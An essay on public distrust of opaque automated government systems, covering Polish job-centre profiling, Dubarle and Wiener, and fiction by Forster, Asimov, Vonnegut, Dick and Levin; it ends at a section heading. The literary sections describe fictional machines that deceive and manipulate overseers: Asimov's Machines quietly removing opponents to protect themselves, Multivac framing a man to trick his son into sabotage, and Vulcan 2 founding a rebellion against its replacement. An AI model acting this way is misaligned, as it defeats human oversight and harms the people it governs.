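# Public distrust of opaque AI systems that run core state functions

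## What it means to give a state function to a machine nobody can inspect

Governments use software to make decisions about the people they govern, or to guide the officials who make them. A job centre scores unemployed people to decide what help each may apply for. An immigration department sorts visa applications before an officer decides. Some of this software is artificial intelligence in the current sense, a model that has learned patterns from data, and some does little more than add numbers. The people affected often cannot find out the reason for a result, and some suspect the worst. Fiction on the subject is older than the electronic computer, and a Paris newspaper covered it in December 1948, when hardly any such computers existed.

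A *state function* is a task for which a government answers to the public, whether it does the task itself, contracts it out or licenses it. A bus network that a private company runs under a city licence therefore counts. *Delegation* means giving a machine the power to make a decision that officials used to make, or to settle it in practice. An *automated decision system* is any software that makes or steers an official decision, from simple arithmetic to modern AI.

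Such a wide definition makes it easy to conflate different systems. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, reviewed highly cited research on AI in government and found that 31% of the papers motivated their work with one type of system and then studied another. For instance, an author might open with the dangers of inscrutable risk scores and then examine a rule-based eligibility calculator. Their typology runs from rules that programmers write by hand to "agentic" systems, which carry out sequences of actions by themselves, and findings about one end of that range may well not apply to the other.

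### Three degrees of delegation

At the lowest degree of delegation, the machine advises an official by producing a score or a draft, and the official decides. At the next, the machine's answer takes effect unless an official overrules it. At the highest, the machine acts alone, and a person gets involved only if somebody complains afterwards. Rystrøm and colleagues report that earlier research makes a similar division between AI that suggests, offloads or supersedes a human judgement.

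A machine can have more control over a decision in practice than it has on paper. *Human review* is a check by an official who has the authority, time and information to overrule the system. A caseworker who may overrule a score, but has four minutes for each file and cannot see what went into the score, will mostly sign what the screen shows. The machine then decides most of her cases, even if the rules may describe it as an adviser.

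Delegation also moves power from the officials who handle cases to the people who design the software. Rystrøm and colleagues use a distinction that Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two scholars of public administration, drew in 2002. In a "street-level" bureaucracy an official judges each case, while in a "system-level" one designers write the judgement into software once, for everybody. A clerk who thought a rule absurd could sometimes bend it for the person in front of her, but designers can't do this because they never meet that person.

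### Where opacity comes from

A system is *opaque* when the people it affects, and sometimes its operators, cannot find out why it decided as it did. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell set out three sources of opacity, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists as intentional secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that machine learning produces at scale. Burrell separated them because each calls for a different remedy. For example, a court order that opens a secret file will not make a vast model intelligible.

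When a system is secret, somebody knows how it works and will not tell. The philosopher Vincent Müller, in *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), calls this "shallow opacity", because the party in power could find a justification if it wanted to. Decision-makers tend to say either that the formula is a trade secret or that people who knew it would game it to collect benefits they do not merit. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think both excuses get far too much deference. They treat the decision-maker as an agent who acts for the public but has interests of its own, and who can use the secrecy meant to prevent gaming to hide bias or inefficiency. They would start with error rates for each group, since an agency can publish those without helping a cheat or a competitor. If the rates were uneven, the agency would have to explain why and perhaps disclose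 more.

Even a simple system can be opaque in this way. According to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*, the Polish labour ministry introduced a scoring system in May 2014 that divided the unemployed into three categories. The category determined which programmes a person could get, such as vocational training or an apprenticeship. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, describes one question about the main obstacle to returning to work, which had 22 preset answers. The system turned the answers into a score and the score into a profile. Someone without technical training could probably have followed the process if given the scoring rules. But applicants at job centres did not know how the scoring worked, and the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Applicants therefore had little *contestability*, the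 practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed.

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a scholarly article on the Polish system, argues that official talk of scientific progress "created a smokescreen" for a change in the social rights of the unemployed. The law had previously opened services to defined groups, but experts whom nobody could name then put the selection criteria inside an algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that state auditors found the system ineffective and capable of discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work.

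Publishing the Polish rules would have removed much of the secrecy. Publication does less for readers who lack the training to use what is published, which is Burrell's second source of opacity. A benefit claimant who is given the source code of the program that cut her payment has an exact account of the rule, but she cannot read it. The volume of material can make matters worse. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) borrows from earlier work the idea of a "transparency paradox", in which too much visibility reduces transparency, and recommends giving each audience the information relevant to it. A claimant who cannot read the code can still hire an expert.

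Even experts may be unable to explain the decisions of a large learned model. Such a model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the model's outputs fit past data. Nobody writes down the resulting rule. If a tax office uses a model with millions of weights to pick returns for audit, an engineer may understand every type of operation in it and still be unable to say why it picked one return and not another. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that the number of connections and weights can make it infeasible for even competent people to interrogate the full system. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes Burrell, who attributes the problem to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Users can ask a modern language model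 for its reasons, but the reasons it states may not be the real ones. Cofone and Strandburg think people overstate technical opacity, because an agency that cannot explain an individual output can still disclose the main features of the training data, the chief design choices and the error rate.

Division of labour can also make a system opaque, even one without a learned model. Each person understands one part and nobody understands the whole, as with the engineers in E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops". Rystrøm and colleagues show how even a readable rule can go wrong, using the example of a program that refuses benefits to anyone whose continuous unemployment exceeds six months, and so may disadvantage women who take maternity leave. Suppose a lawyer knows the purpose of the rule, a programmer knows how the code counts months, and a records clerk knows how the database stores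 maternity leave. None of them would see a mistake in their own part. Real benefit systems can contain thousands of intersecting rules, and responsibility for them is also divided, among the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system and the vendor that built it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* proposes keeping records of the whole process, including the organisational steps, so that somebody can reconstruct it later.

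Defenders of automation stress that human officials can be opaque too. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks studied public services in Indiana, Los Angeles and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Administrators there told her that nobody can know what a caseworker is thinking without using big data to find patterns in the caseworker's decisions. Carrigan (2019), in *Humans as blackboxes, machines as transparent*, quotes her reply that she finds a philosophy that treats people as unknowable and machines as transparent "deeply troubling". The administrators are partly right. A caseworker may hide a prejudice or be unaware of it, and the reason she writes in the file may not be the real one. But a claimant can question her, a supervisor can compare her decisions with a colleague's, and her prejudice affects only her own cases, whereas a flaw in shared software can affect everybody's.

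### Distrust, lack of trust and loss of legitimacy

*Distrust* is the expectation that a system or the people behind it will do harm or serve someone else, which is more than a lack of trust. Someone who has never heard of a scoring system neither trusts nor distrusts it, so a survey that records only low trust does not separate suspicious people from uninformed ones.

Opacity by itself leaves people ignorant, so something else must make them suspicious. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's algorithmic sorting of visa applications, suggests that one cause may be the "folk theories" that people who face such systems form about how they work. People build these theories from partial information, prior beliefs and interpretations they share with others. An agency that keeps its rules secret makes it hard for anyone to tell whether the theories are right.

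*Algorithm aversion* means preferring a human decision-maker to a machine that performs as well or better. Avoiding a machine that performs worse is sensible and does not count. *Scapegoating* means blaming a person, group or machine for a harm it did not cause, or for more than its share of a harm. Scapegoating is hard to recognise when a system is opaque, because nobody can tell what each party's share was.

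*Legitimacy* is the public's acceptance that a decision-maker has the right to decide, even when the decision is unwelcome. The loser of a lawsuit may think the judge is mistaken and still pay. A person might also believe that a machine sentences offenders accurately but deny that it has the right to sentence anyone. In *Lecture I* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that law has two accidental virtues. Law has to be public to work, which gives people at least some opportunity to criticise it. It also presupposes that people can break it, which leaves room for open disobedience. Algorithmic governance can work without either. Software that blocks a forbidden act in advance works just as well when nobody knows the rule. On this argument, an agency could make its system more accurate, reduce much of the distrust, and still have a legitimacy problem.

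### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's reply

On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* printed a review of *Cybernetics* under a headline about a step "towards the governing machine". In the book, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener announced a science of control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic who, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, later became dean of philosophy at the Institut Catholique in Paris. In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) counts the review among the very first articles on the new calculators in the general press, and notes that France certainly had no real computer at the time.

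Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), an activist pamphlet, reprints Dubarle's text in full. Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect information on subjects such as production and markets. It would then work out how the situation was likely to develop, given average human psychology and the measures open to a government. He hoped such a machine might one day make up for "l'insuffisance aujourd'hui patente des têtes et des appareils coutumiers de la politique" (the now obvious inadequacy of the heads and customary apparatus of politics), though he was unsure whether this would be for good or ill.

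Dubarle thought a governing machine was possible in theory. Human affairs yield only probabilities, but the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns already worked with probabilities. Governing also requires choosing good moves, and the prospect of chess-playing machines suggested that a machine could do this within limits. Dubarle then drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's game theory. He compared politics to a game with many players and incomplete rules, in which a state that owned the machine would be the shrewdest player at every level. Everyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperating with the plan, so the state could impose it without outside violence.

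Besides the volume of data, the obstacle was that people respond to each result, which changes the rules of the human game. Dubarle cited the Gallup organisation's wrong forecast of the presidential election that Harry Truman had just won. He saw only two conditions that could keep the predictions stable. Either the mass of players stays sufficiently unaware, while informed players exploit their ignorance and perhaps work to maintain it, or the masses have enough goodwill to leave decisions to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges.

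The first condition makes opacity necessary to the machine, since its forecasts hold only while the governed fail to understand the game. The second requires legitimacy but gives no one a reason to grant it. Dubarle feared a worldwide state in which the "statistical happiness" of the masses depended on deliberate injustice, "pire que l'enfer à toute âme lucide" (worse than hell for every clear-sighted soul). Given that fear, his advice was oddly mild. He said the cyberneticians should add some serious anthropologists to their teams, and perhaps a philosopher.

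In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) loosely translated long stretches of Dubarle's article and answered it. Dubarle's machine takes account of the measures a government could adopt, but Wiener translated these as measurable quantities, which leaves the policy options out of the calculation. In the 1954 revision, he wrote that the machine is "not frightening because of any danger that it may achieve autonomous control over humanity". He thought it was far too crude for that. The danger he saw was that one person, or "a block of human beings", would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Political leaders might even do this without machines, by governing through techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if they had been conceived mechanically. Wiener thought that planners on both sides of the Cold War were already doing something like this. He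 also classed bureaus, armies and corporations as machines of "flesh and blood".

On this view, as on Cofone and Strandburg's three-quarters of a century later, the danger lies in agents who can turn a system to their own ends. But Wiener thought the machine itself still had to be inspected. He wrote that nobody should let a decision-making machine settle human conduct without having "previously examined the laws of its action". He also worried that a machine that learns might not decide as people would have, and warned that anyone who hands their responsibility to such a machine will end up bearing it themselves.

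Dubarle had meanwhile lost enthusiasm for the idea. According to Triclot, he told readers of the review *Esprit* in September 1950 that the resources for an effective scientific government had hardly begun to exist, and that there was time to think about it.

Wiener had become more worried by the time he wrote *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described draughts programs that adjusted their own play and, after 10 to 20 hours of working and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. He now held that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and be dangerous for that reason. He wrote that automation deprives both designer and operator of "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

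That weakens Wiener's earlier answer, which had pictured the machine as helpless in the hands of its users. A group can use a system to control other people without understanding how it produces its results, and in that case identifying the people responsible does not explain the results. He also did not expect review to solve the problem. He granted that people might eventually understand any given machine, but because it works faster than they do, they might not understand it until long after it had finished its task.

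## How stories make a ruling machine impossible to understand

Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand a machine. Writers who want nobody ever to understand it have to give a reason, or readers will wonder why no character opens the machine up and looks. They have found several. Their characters also tend to decide that the machine cannot be at fault, so they look for a guilty person when something goes wrong.

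### Divided knowledge in "The Machine Stops"

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small hexagonal room. Buttons supply food, music, hot baths and conversation. A Central Committee governs, and it publishes the Book of the Machine, which gives instructions for every contingency. The Committee decides who may have children and punishes offenders with "Homelessness", expulsion to the surface, whose air everyone believes is deadly. Vashti, who lectures on music, is content with this life, but her son Kuno is not.

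In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Machine is opaque because of an extreme division of labour, not because anyone keeps its workings secret. Its builders left full directions, and their successors each mastered a portion. But the better people knew their own duties, the less they understood their neighbours', until "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". Somebody should be able to read all the directions and put the portions together, but Forster adds a culture in which nobody wants to. A celebrated lecturer warns his audience to "beware of first-hand ideas" and advises them to study the French Revolution through a chain of ten intermediaries. The authorities abolish respirators, without which nobody can visit the surface, and most people accept this quietly, though it leaves them with nothing outside the Machine to compare it with.

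The collapse begins with gasping sighs in Vashti's favourite symphonies. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which oversees the part of the Machine that repairs the rest, and it promises to fix the fault shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it takes no personal complaints and that her complaint about the mending committee must go through that same committee. She asks whether anyone else has complained, but the committee calls the question "unmechanical" and refuses to answer. A friend of hers hears a jarring noise and cannot tell whether it comes from the wall or from inside his head. If either of them knew how many others had complained, they would at least know that the fault was real and widespread.

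The repairs never come, and people get used to the faults. Vashti starts to hear the sighs as part of the melody. The artificial fruit goes mouldy, the bath water stinks and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes, and each time people complain bitterly, then give in and forget. No single fault is bad enough to make anyone ask what is happening to the Machine, and people judge each new fault by a lower standard than the last.

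Then beds fail to appear all over the world, and people can't adapt to going without sleep. They still trust the Machine and decide that somebody is meddling with it, perhaps to make himself king, and they call for his death. The committee calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus needs repair. This is the most honest official statement in the story, but the apparatus stays broken because no one knows how to fix it. The famous lecturer asks people to wait patiently for it to recover, as they would for a sick friend.

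By this time dependence has turned into religion. Early in the story Vashti kisses her Book three times in private, half ashamed, and tells Kuno that she worships nothing. Later people openly pray to the lifts or the viewing plates to intercede with the Machine as a whole, although in theory it is still "the creation and the implement of man". Anyone who rejects the minimum creed risks Homelessness. So when the air turns foul and the light fades, most people pray. Some talk of a provisional dictatorship, and the inhabitants of Sumatra are told to study the workings of a power station in France. Finally the whole communication system breaks down without warning, and the underground civilisation dies.

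Forster describes the complaints and the slow lowering of standards much better than he explains how people lost control of the Machine. He attributes the loss of control to an "invincible pressure" from no known source, which the Central Committee obeyed but did not cause, and he doesn't explain that pressure. The ending also requires one machine to serve the entire planet, so that nobody has a working alternative.

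### Machines designed by machines in "The Evitable Conflict"

Forster's people could have recovered their knowledge if they had cared to, but Asimov (1950) imagined machines that people could not understand however curious they were. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, four Machines run the world economy, one for each Planetary Region. A team of mathematicians spent several years calculating an artificial brain that could do similar calculations. They used it to calculate a more complicated brain, then used that one to calculate the next, and so on for ten steps. Vincent Silver, the manufacturer's director of research, says that an error in the circuits would violate the laws of nature, and that no human being could check the circuits.

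The Machines are robots, so they obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. They have ended unemployment, famine and war. But Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small failures. World Steel has overproduced by 20,000 long tons, the Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden have fallen short, and a hydroponics plant at Tientsin has laid men off. Byerley's staff gave a Machine the data for the steel decision, its own answer and the actual result, and asked it to explain the difference. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

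Silver doubts that the Machine lacked data. He suggests that the data implied the Machine could harm someone, and that the First Law therefore prevented it from admitting it could give any answer. Byerley then visits the officials who run the four regions, and each has an ordinary explanation.

Ching, in Shanghai, blames complexity. Waste has risen about a hundredfold since the Machine's first years, though it is still below a tenth of one per cent of turnover, and the yeast industry has grown twentyfold. But he finds it odd that the Machine let a competitor ruin Rama Vrasayana, an iodine producer, without warning him to modernise. In the Tropic Region, Ngoma blames an engineer, Francisco Villafranca, for a cave-in on the canal. Villafranca protested that he had followed the Machine's answer exactly and that the answer had since changed. Ngoma offered him a lower post, and he resigned. Madame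 Szegeczowska, in Europe, doubts that the company running the Almaden mines consulted the Machine at all.

Mackenzie, in Ottawa, knows the most about robots. He says false data can't deceive the Machine, because it compares each new fact with all its other data. If someone entered 57 degrees Fahrenheit as the average July temperature in Iowa, it would not return an answer. He also thinks people overrate it. Expert buyers still grade cotton by pulling at a tuft and feeling it, and the Machine can't replace them because the buyers can't say what they are testing for. The buyers are as opaque as the Machine, but nobody in the story worries about them, presumably because one buyer's mistakes affect only a few bales.

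Byerley concludes that if the Machines cannot err and nobody can feed them false data, somebody must be ignoring their answers. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men who resent being "the Machine's office-boy". Villafranca and Vrasayana are members, as are five directors of World Steel and at least one man at the mining company. Byerley proposes to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts, and require applicants for executive and technical jobs to swear that they do not belong to it. He admits that this would mean giving up some basic civil liberties.

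Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's expert on robot behaviour, tells him it won't work. If an executive disobeys, the Machine learns how far and in which direction he strays and adjusts its next answer so that he ends up doing the right thing anyway. Disobedience therefore can't explain the failures, and she infers that they are deliberate. The Machines serve humanity as a whole, so the First Law now forbids them to harm humanity. The worst harm would be economic chaos, most likely caused by the destruction of the Machines. So they protect themselves for everyone's sake by gently easing their opponents out of positions of influence. Vrasayana, for example, gets another job with less responsibility.

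Calvin's Machines avoid the problem that worried Dubarle because they account for people's reactions in advance. If Calvin is right, they still keep their subjects ignorant, for the subjects' own good.

### Could anyone check Calvin's inference?

Byerley protests that she doesn't really know all this. He is right, but he could have found out more than he did.

Much of Calvin's case depends on the losses having fallen on members of the Society, whom a random fault would not single out. But Byerley began with the failures and then looked for members among the class of executives from which the Society recruits. To know whether the pattern is real, he would also have to know how many members suffered no losses and how many non-members did. As the head of the world government he could order that count, but he never thinks to. The layoffs at Tientsin, one of his original examples, also fit the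 pattern badly, because neither he nor Calvin connects them with any member of the Society. Ching's explanation, that the Machine has to predict fads in yeast flavours and sometimes gets them wrong, is adequate.

The best physical evidence from the canal would be a copy of the Machine's first answer, which would show whether Villafranca had followed it. If he had, Byerley's theory of sabotage would fail in this case and Calvin's would become more likely, though an intermittent fault could also produce two different answers. Ngoma searches his desk for the papers and can't find them. If Calvin is right, Villafranca told the truth and was a scapegoat for a cave-in that the Machine had arranged. Ngoma had dismissed his story partly because Villafranca belonged to a group that disliked the Machines.

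Byerley could test a Machine by comparing the instructions it gave to real members of the Society and to non-members for similar plants, if the regions kept those instructions. This would be better than giving the Machine the same problem twice, naming a loyal executive the first time and a member of the Society the second, because Mackenzie's account implies that the Machine would detect an invented executive whose details did not fit the rest of its data. Byerley could not use the other three Machines as a check, because each takes the others' results as part of its own data.

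All of this could show, at best, that a Machine treats its opponents differently, but not why. A hostile Machine that wanted to stay in power would also get rid of the people who wanted to switch it off, mildly enough to avoid alarming everyone else, and would decline to explain. Calvin makes one prediction that might help. She says Byerley will meet obstacles at every turn if he tries to ban the Society. A Machine that cared only about its own survival would perhaps welcome a ban on its enemies, so interference from the Machines would count slightly in favour of her view. But a law stripping people of their liberties would meet obstacles anyway, and the story ends before he tries it.

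For Calvin, the First Law separates a benevolent Machine from a hostile one, but nobody has verified that the law survived ten steps of design that no human can follow. She also changes the law so that it protects humanity as a whole. A ruined factory owner would be evidence against the Machine under the original law, but under her version he is a small sacrifice for the greater number. She then says that the best future might be a farming society, a caste system or complete anarchy, and that people would resist it because they know only what they are used to. On that view, neither prosperity nor misery could prove her wrong.

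Her reading of the Machine's reply is weak too. In ordinary English, a matter that "admits of no explanation" is one that nobody can explain, but she insists that the Machine did not deny there was an explanation and was merely unwilling to admit one. Earlier that evening she had told Byerley that her one method, interpreting a robot's behaviour through the Laws, was "virtually useless" on these Machines because they are so specialised. By the end she asks him to rely on a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots.

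In fairness to Calvin, her account explains more than Byerley's if the Machines cannot err or be fooled, which he had already accepted. The problem is that those premises come from experts, one of whom has just said that he cannot inspect the Machines he is vouching for. With better records, somebody in the story could probably have worked out whether the Machines were malfunctioning or acting on purpose, but nobody could have known whether that purpose was kind.

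Asimov Reviews, a website about Isaac Asimov's fiction, describes Byerley as "vaguely disturbed" by Calvin's answer. Its review of another story attributes to Asimov a paternalistic belief that properly programmed machines can look after people's future better than people can. "The Evitable Conflict" fits that description, but Asimov also has Byerley, a sensible man, object. When Byerley hears that humanity has lost its say in its own future, he calls it horrible, and Calvin replies that it may be wonderful.

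### Multivac and the vote

Asimov's "Franchise" (1955) was his first story to treat computers as computers rather than as immobile robots, according to Inventaire's catalogue entry, *Franchise*. Its computer, Multivac, appears in a loosely connected series of stories. A reader who wants to believe that Multivac means well can no longer appeal to the First Law of Robotics.

The economist Tyler Cowen summarises the plot of an Isaac Asimov story in *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). In November 2008, Multivac, a machine half a mile long and three storeys high, takes in most of the available information about economic and political conditions and estimates who will win the election. It cannot measure certain social influences, so it picks one representative citizen and asks him questions, such as what he thinks of the price of eggs.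 His answers and the machine's estimate together settle the result. *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*, in The Forward, adds that the man is called Norman Muller, that his questioning takes three hours, and that the story ends with praise for a "free, untrammeled franchise".

A ballot is easy to understand because each vote for a candidate brings that candidate closer to winning. Muller does not know how his opinion of eggs affects the result, or even which candidate it helps. A citizen still takes part ceremonially, which gives the outcome some of the legitimacy of an election, but he conveys nothing to the government that he would recognise as a choice.

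Asimov Reviews points out that computers in the 1950s were starting to predict election results from a small number of votes, and that Asimov merely extended the idea. But his extension removes an important check. A forecaster who works from early returns learns within hours whether the forecast was right, and Gallup's mistake about Truman came to light because officials counted the votes. In "Franchise", Multivac's estimate replaces the count, so nobody can discover that it was wrong, and the public cannot tell an accurate Multivac from a poor one.

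### A machine with an aim of its own

In Asimov's 1958 story *All the Troubles of the World*, Multivac has a purpose that its operators do not suspect. It directs the economy and holds the private thoughts of every adult, who must start supplying them at eighteen. Each day it uses data on four billion people to predict who will commit a crime. The morning report is six inches thick, and no human could read it all. Bernard Gulliman, who is serving a one-year term as chairman of the Central Board of Corrections, skims it and hopes to be the first chairman to serve without a murder. His co-ordinator, Ali Othman, has left one entry off Gulliman's list because he expects him, as an elected politician, to panic and make matters worse.

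The entry names Joseph Manners of Baltimore, with a probability of 12.3%. The probability rises to 17.3% after Othman has him watched and then confines him to his house, and to 22.4% after officers arrest him. They won't tell him what crime he is supposed to be planning, and they ignore his objection that the law does not allow arrest for a plan. His elder son, who became an adult that day, says that "Multivac doesn't make mistakes" and wonders whether his father has some subconscious resentment. The officials suspect accomplices, although Multivac has named none.

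Manners is innocent. Multivac keeps no separate file on anyone under eighteen, so the entry refers to his younger son, Ben, who is sixteen. Ben has gone to a public terminal to ask how he can help his father. The printed answer directs him into the interior of Multivac in Washington and tells him to move a small lever when a light turns red. Doing so would burn out enough circuits to require a month of repairs, but guards stop him. Othman works out that Multivac accused the father so that the son would ask for help, and that it chose this family because Ben looks like a page who works in the building.

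That explains why the probability was rising. It measured the progress of Multivac's plan, not Manners's intentions as the officials had thought, and each step they took against him moved the plan forward.

Othman has the kind of evidence that Byerley lacked. The Baltimore terminal kept a record of the boy's question and the answer, and Multivac was unable to suppress its own forecast of the danger. He then asks Multivac what it wants more than anything else, which nobody has asked before, and it replies, "I want to die." The reply is believable mainly because it fits what Multivac has already done. Othman doesn't expect to have such evidence again. He says that "with further practice, it will probably learn deceit," hiding some facts and failing to record others. After that, nobody could tell a sincere answer from a false one.

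He thinks Multivac is tired of carrying everybody's troubles. If so, it wants something for itself, and getting it would bring down the government and the economy as a side effect. That would make it neither the guardian Calvin believes in nor a tyrant. Calvin never considers a machine like that, and tests for hostility could easily miss it.

### The oracle that nobody obeyed

In Isaac Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), the computer Multivac is credited with Earth's victory over an alien enemy, but the three men closest to the decisions confess to one another that they did not trust it. Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov's The Machine That Won the War* (2021) describes the confessions in order. Henderson, who was responsible for the input data, thought it unreliable and altered it by intuition. Jablonsky knew that Multivac was not working properly and corrected its output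 by intuition. Swift, who directed the war, believed none of the results, which he calls a "manmade interpretation of manmade data". In the ending, which Freedman (2024) quotes at length in *Dystopian Visions*, Swift says that he used a much older and simpler computing device whenever he had a hard decision to make. He then flips a coin and asks the others to call it.

An engineer who took this Multivac apart and understood every circuit would learn nothing about how Earth fought the war. Three people each know part of the explanation. Knowledge of the Machine is also divided among people in Forster's story, but these three have deliberately hidden their parts from one another.

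Each adjustment was defensible on its own. Freedman, who writes about teaching computing, builds room for the user's own adjustments into his spreadsheets because people sometimes need to apply common sense. But he does this openly, whereas Jablonsky corrected results without knowing that Henderson had already changed the data, so he may well have been correcting Henderson's corrections. Swift's coin then made both men's work irrelevant.

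Interesting Literature's *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov’s ‘The Machine That Won the War’* (2023) equates Swift's trust in the coin with trust in Multivac, since either lets him avoid personal responsibility. It also recalls Henderson's remark that the people who programmed the machines were looking out for themselves. The secrecy protected all of them, and they can safely confess only because their side won. If Earth had lost, the public would presumably have blamed Multivac for orders Swift had decided by coin toss.

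## How stories turn distrust into revolt

Few characters in the stories discussed so far fight back. Forster's people mostly pray, and Norman Muller answers questions for three hours. In other stories, the governed rebel. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Computers* describes revolutions against a more or less benign ruling machine as long commonplace in the genre, and its examples include Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) and Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970).

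Those two novels share most of their plot with Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) and a late Multivac story by Asimov. In all four, people resent the machine, a group forms to speak for them, the group decides whom to blame, and somebody attacks. The stories differ in who is really directing the rebels and whether the rebels want what they are fighting for.

### The first grievance

In *Player Piano* (Vonnegut, 1952), engineers automate America's factories during a third world war, while most of the workers are away fighting. The workers come home to find that nobody needs them, and they riot. The novel covers this first uprising in two clauses near the start, after the authorities have put down the riots and jailed thousands under antisabotage laws. The scene is set ten years after the war, with a factory manager called Paul Proteus petting a cat in his office.

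In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, a central computer, EPICAC XIV, runs the economy. Franklin (2000) writes in *Computers in Fiction* that the country's real political power lies in this computer. People outside a small technical elite can join a huge army or the "Reeks and Wrecks", who pretend to do useless jobs. They have houses but no purpose. Vonnegut got the idea at General Electric, where he saw a computer-operated machine cutting turbine blades. He told an interviewer in 1973 that letting a little box make the decisions made perfect sense and wasn't vicious, but was too bad for people who got their dignity from their jobs.

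In *The Life and Times of Multivac* (Asimov, 1976), people who are far more comfortable make much the same complaint. The story first appeared in the *New York Times Magazine* in January 1975. Great catastrophes have left five million people on Earth, and they live long, safe lives while robots under Multivac do the work. "We live worthlessly now," Noreen tells her former partner, Ronald Bakst. People may choose any work they like as long as it is unimportant, and Multivac can take even that away. Simon Hines has just lost all his work permits for two years because he tried to smash one of its outlets.

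Dick's characters have less to be grateful for. A world government called Unity controls them from their schooldays onwards and takes its policies from a computer, Vulcan 3. One official, Managing Director Jason Dill, controls what information Vulcan 3 receives, and even his senior colleagues don't know what he withholds. William Barris, a regional director, has to deal with a rebel movement called the Healers, but doesn't know that Dill has been hiding the movement from the computer.

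In *This Perfect Day*, hardly anyone has a grievance because the central computer, UniComp, makes everybody take a monthly drug treatment that keeps them docile as well as healthy. UniComp decides where people live, whom they marry and what job they train for, and advisers teach that wanting to choose is selfish. Everybody dies of a deliberate overdose at about 62, some at 61 and others at 63 so that the deaths look natural. The hero, Chip, wakes from the drugs twice, first when a secret group teaches him how to get a weaker dose and later when an earthquake delays his treatment.

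A survey of Levin's world would find almost universal satisfaction, because the compulsory treatment contains a drug that pacifies people. The same treatment also protects their health, which gives them an ordinary reason not to refuse it.

Opacity does little to start these revolts, except perhaps in Dick's novel. Vonnegut's unemployed, for example, know why they have no work. Opacity matters more once people try to find out whom they are fighting, and on whose behalf.

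### The group that speaks for it

The rebels in *Player Piano* call themselves the Ghost Shirt Society. According to LitCharts' study guide to the novel, they take the name from the Ghost Dance, a Native American religious movement of the early 1890s. In the novel's account, the movement's followers charged into gunfire wearing shirts they believed would stop bullets. The Society's leader, Lasher, a minister with a degree in anthropology, thinks automation has taken away what gave Americans' lives meaning, just as white settlers did to Native Americans.

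Lasher wants a famous name for the movement, and Paul Proteus has inherited one from his father. Paul's employers want him as an informer, so they fire him and spread rumours that he is a saboteur to make the rebels accept him. When he tries to resign, his employers assume he is playing along. Then a bartender drugs his whiskey, and he wakes up among the rebels, who make him their leader in name while Lasher runs the meetings. The rebels recruit Paul without asking him, although they have criticised the system for assigning people their place in the same way.

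In *Vulcan's Hammer*, the Healers believe they are fighting government by computer, but an older computer, Vulcan 2, founded their movement. It feared that Vulcan 3 would replace it and wanted people to overthrow the newer machine. The Healers may have good reasons of their own to rebel, but their revolt also serves Vulcan 2.

The critic Darko Suvin (2022) objects that the novel centres on two bureaucrats, Barris and Dill, while Father Fields, who leads the Healers, never becomes a point of view "as he logically should have". The choice helps Dick hide the computer's role in starting the movement, but readers learn little about what ordinary Healers want, so they can't tell how much of the movement would survive without the computer.

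Levin's rulers manage dissent more patiently. Chip notices that old museum maps show islands missing from modern ones, and he escapes to one of them, Mallorca, where he finds other people whom the treatments failed to control. UniComp's administrators, the "programmers", set the islands aside to isolate troublemakers. They also push the ablest exiles towards attacking the computer, and use these attacks to recruit new members of the ruling class. When Chip leads a party to blow up UniComp's refrigeration system, one of his companions turns out to be a programmers' agent and marches the rest at gunpoint into a luxurious underground city, where the programmers welcome them as new members.

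Nobody seems to be directing the rebels in Asimov's story, perhaps because they are harmless. They are a self-appointed Congress of 14 men and women, and Multivac lets them talk freely because, as Asimov puts it, talk is unimportant and only acts need preventing or punishing. Bakst left the Congress because he also thought talk was unimportant. He then gave evidence against Hines, a friend of the Congress. Noreen calls this a betrayal and tells him the Congress will shun him. Their disapproval is useful to Bakst, because Multivac remarks on receiving him that his fellow human beings disapprove of him.

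### Who gets the blame

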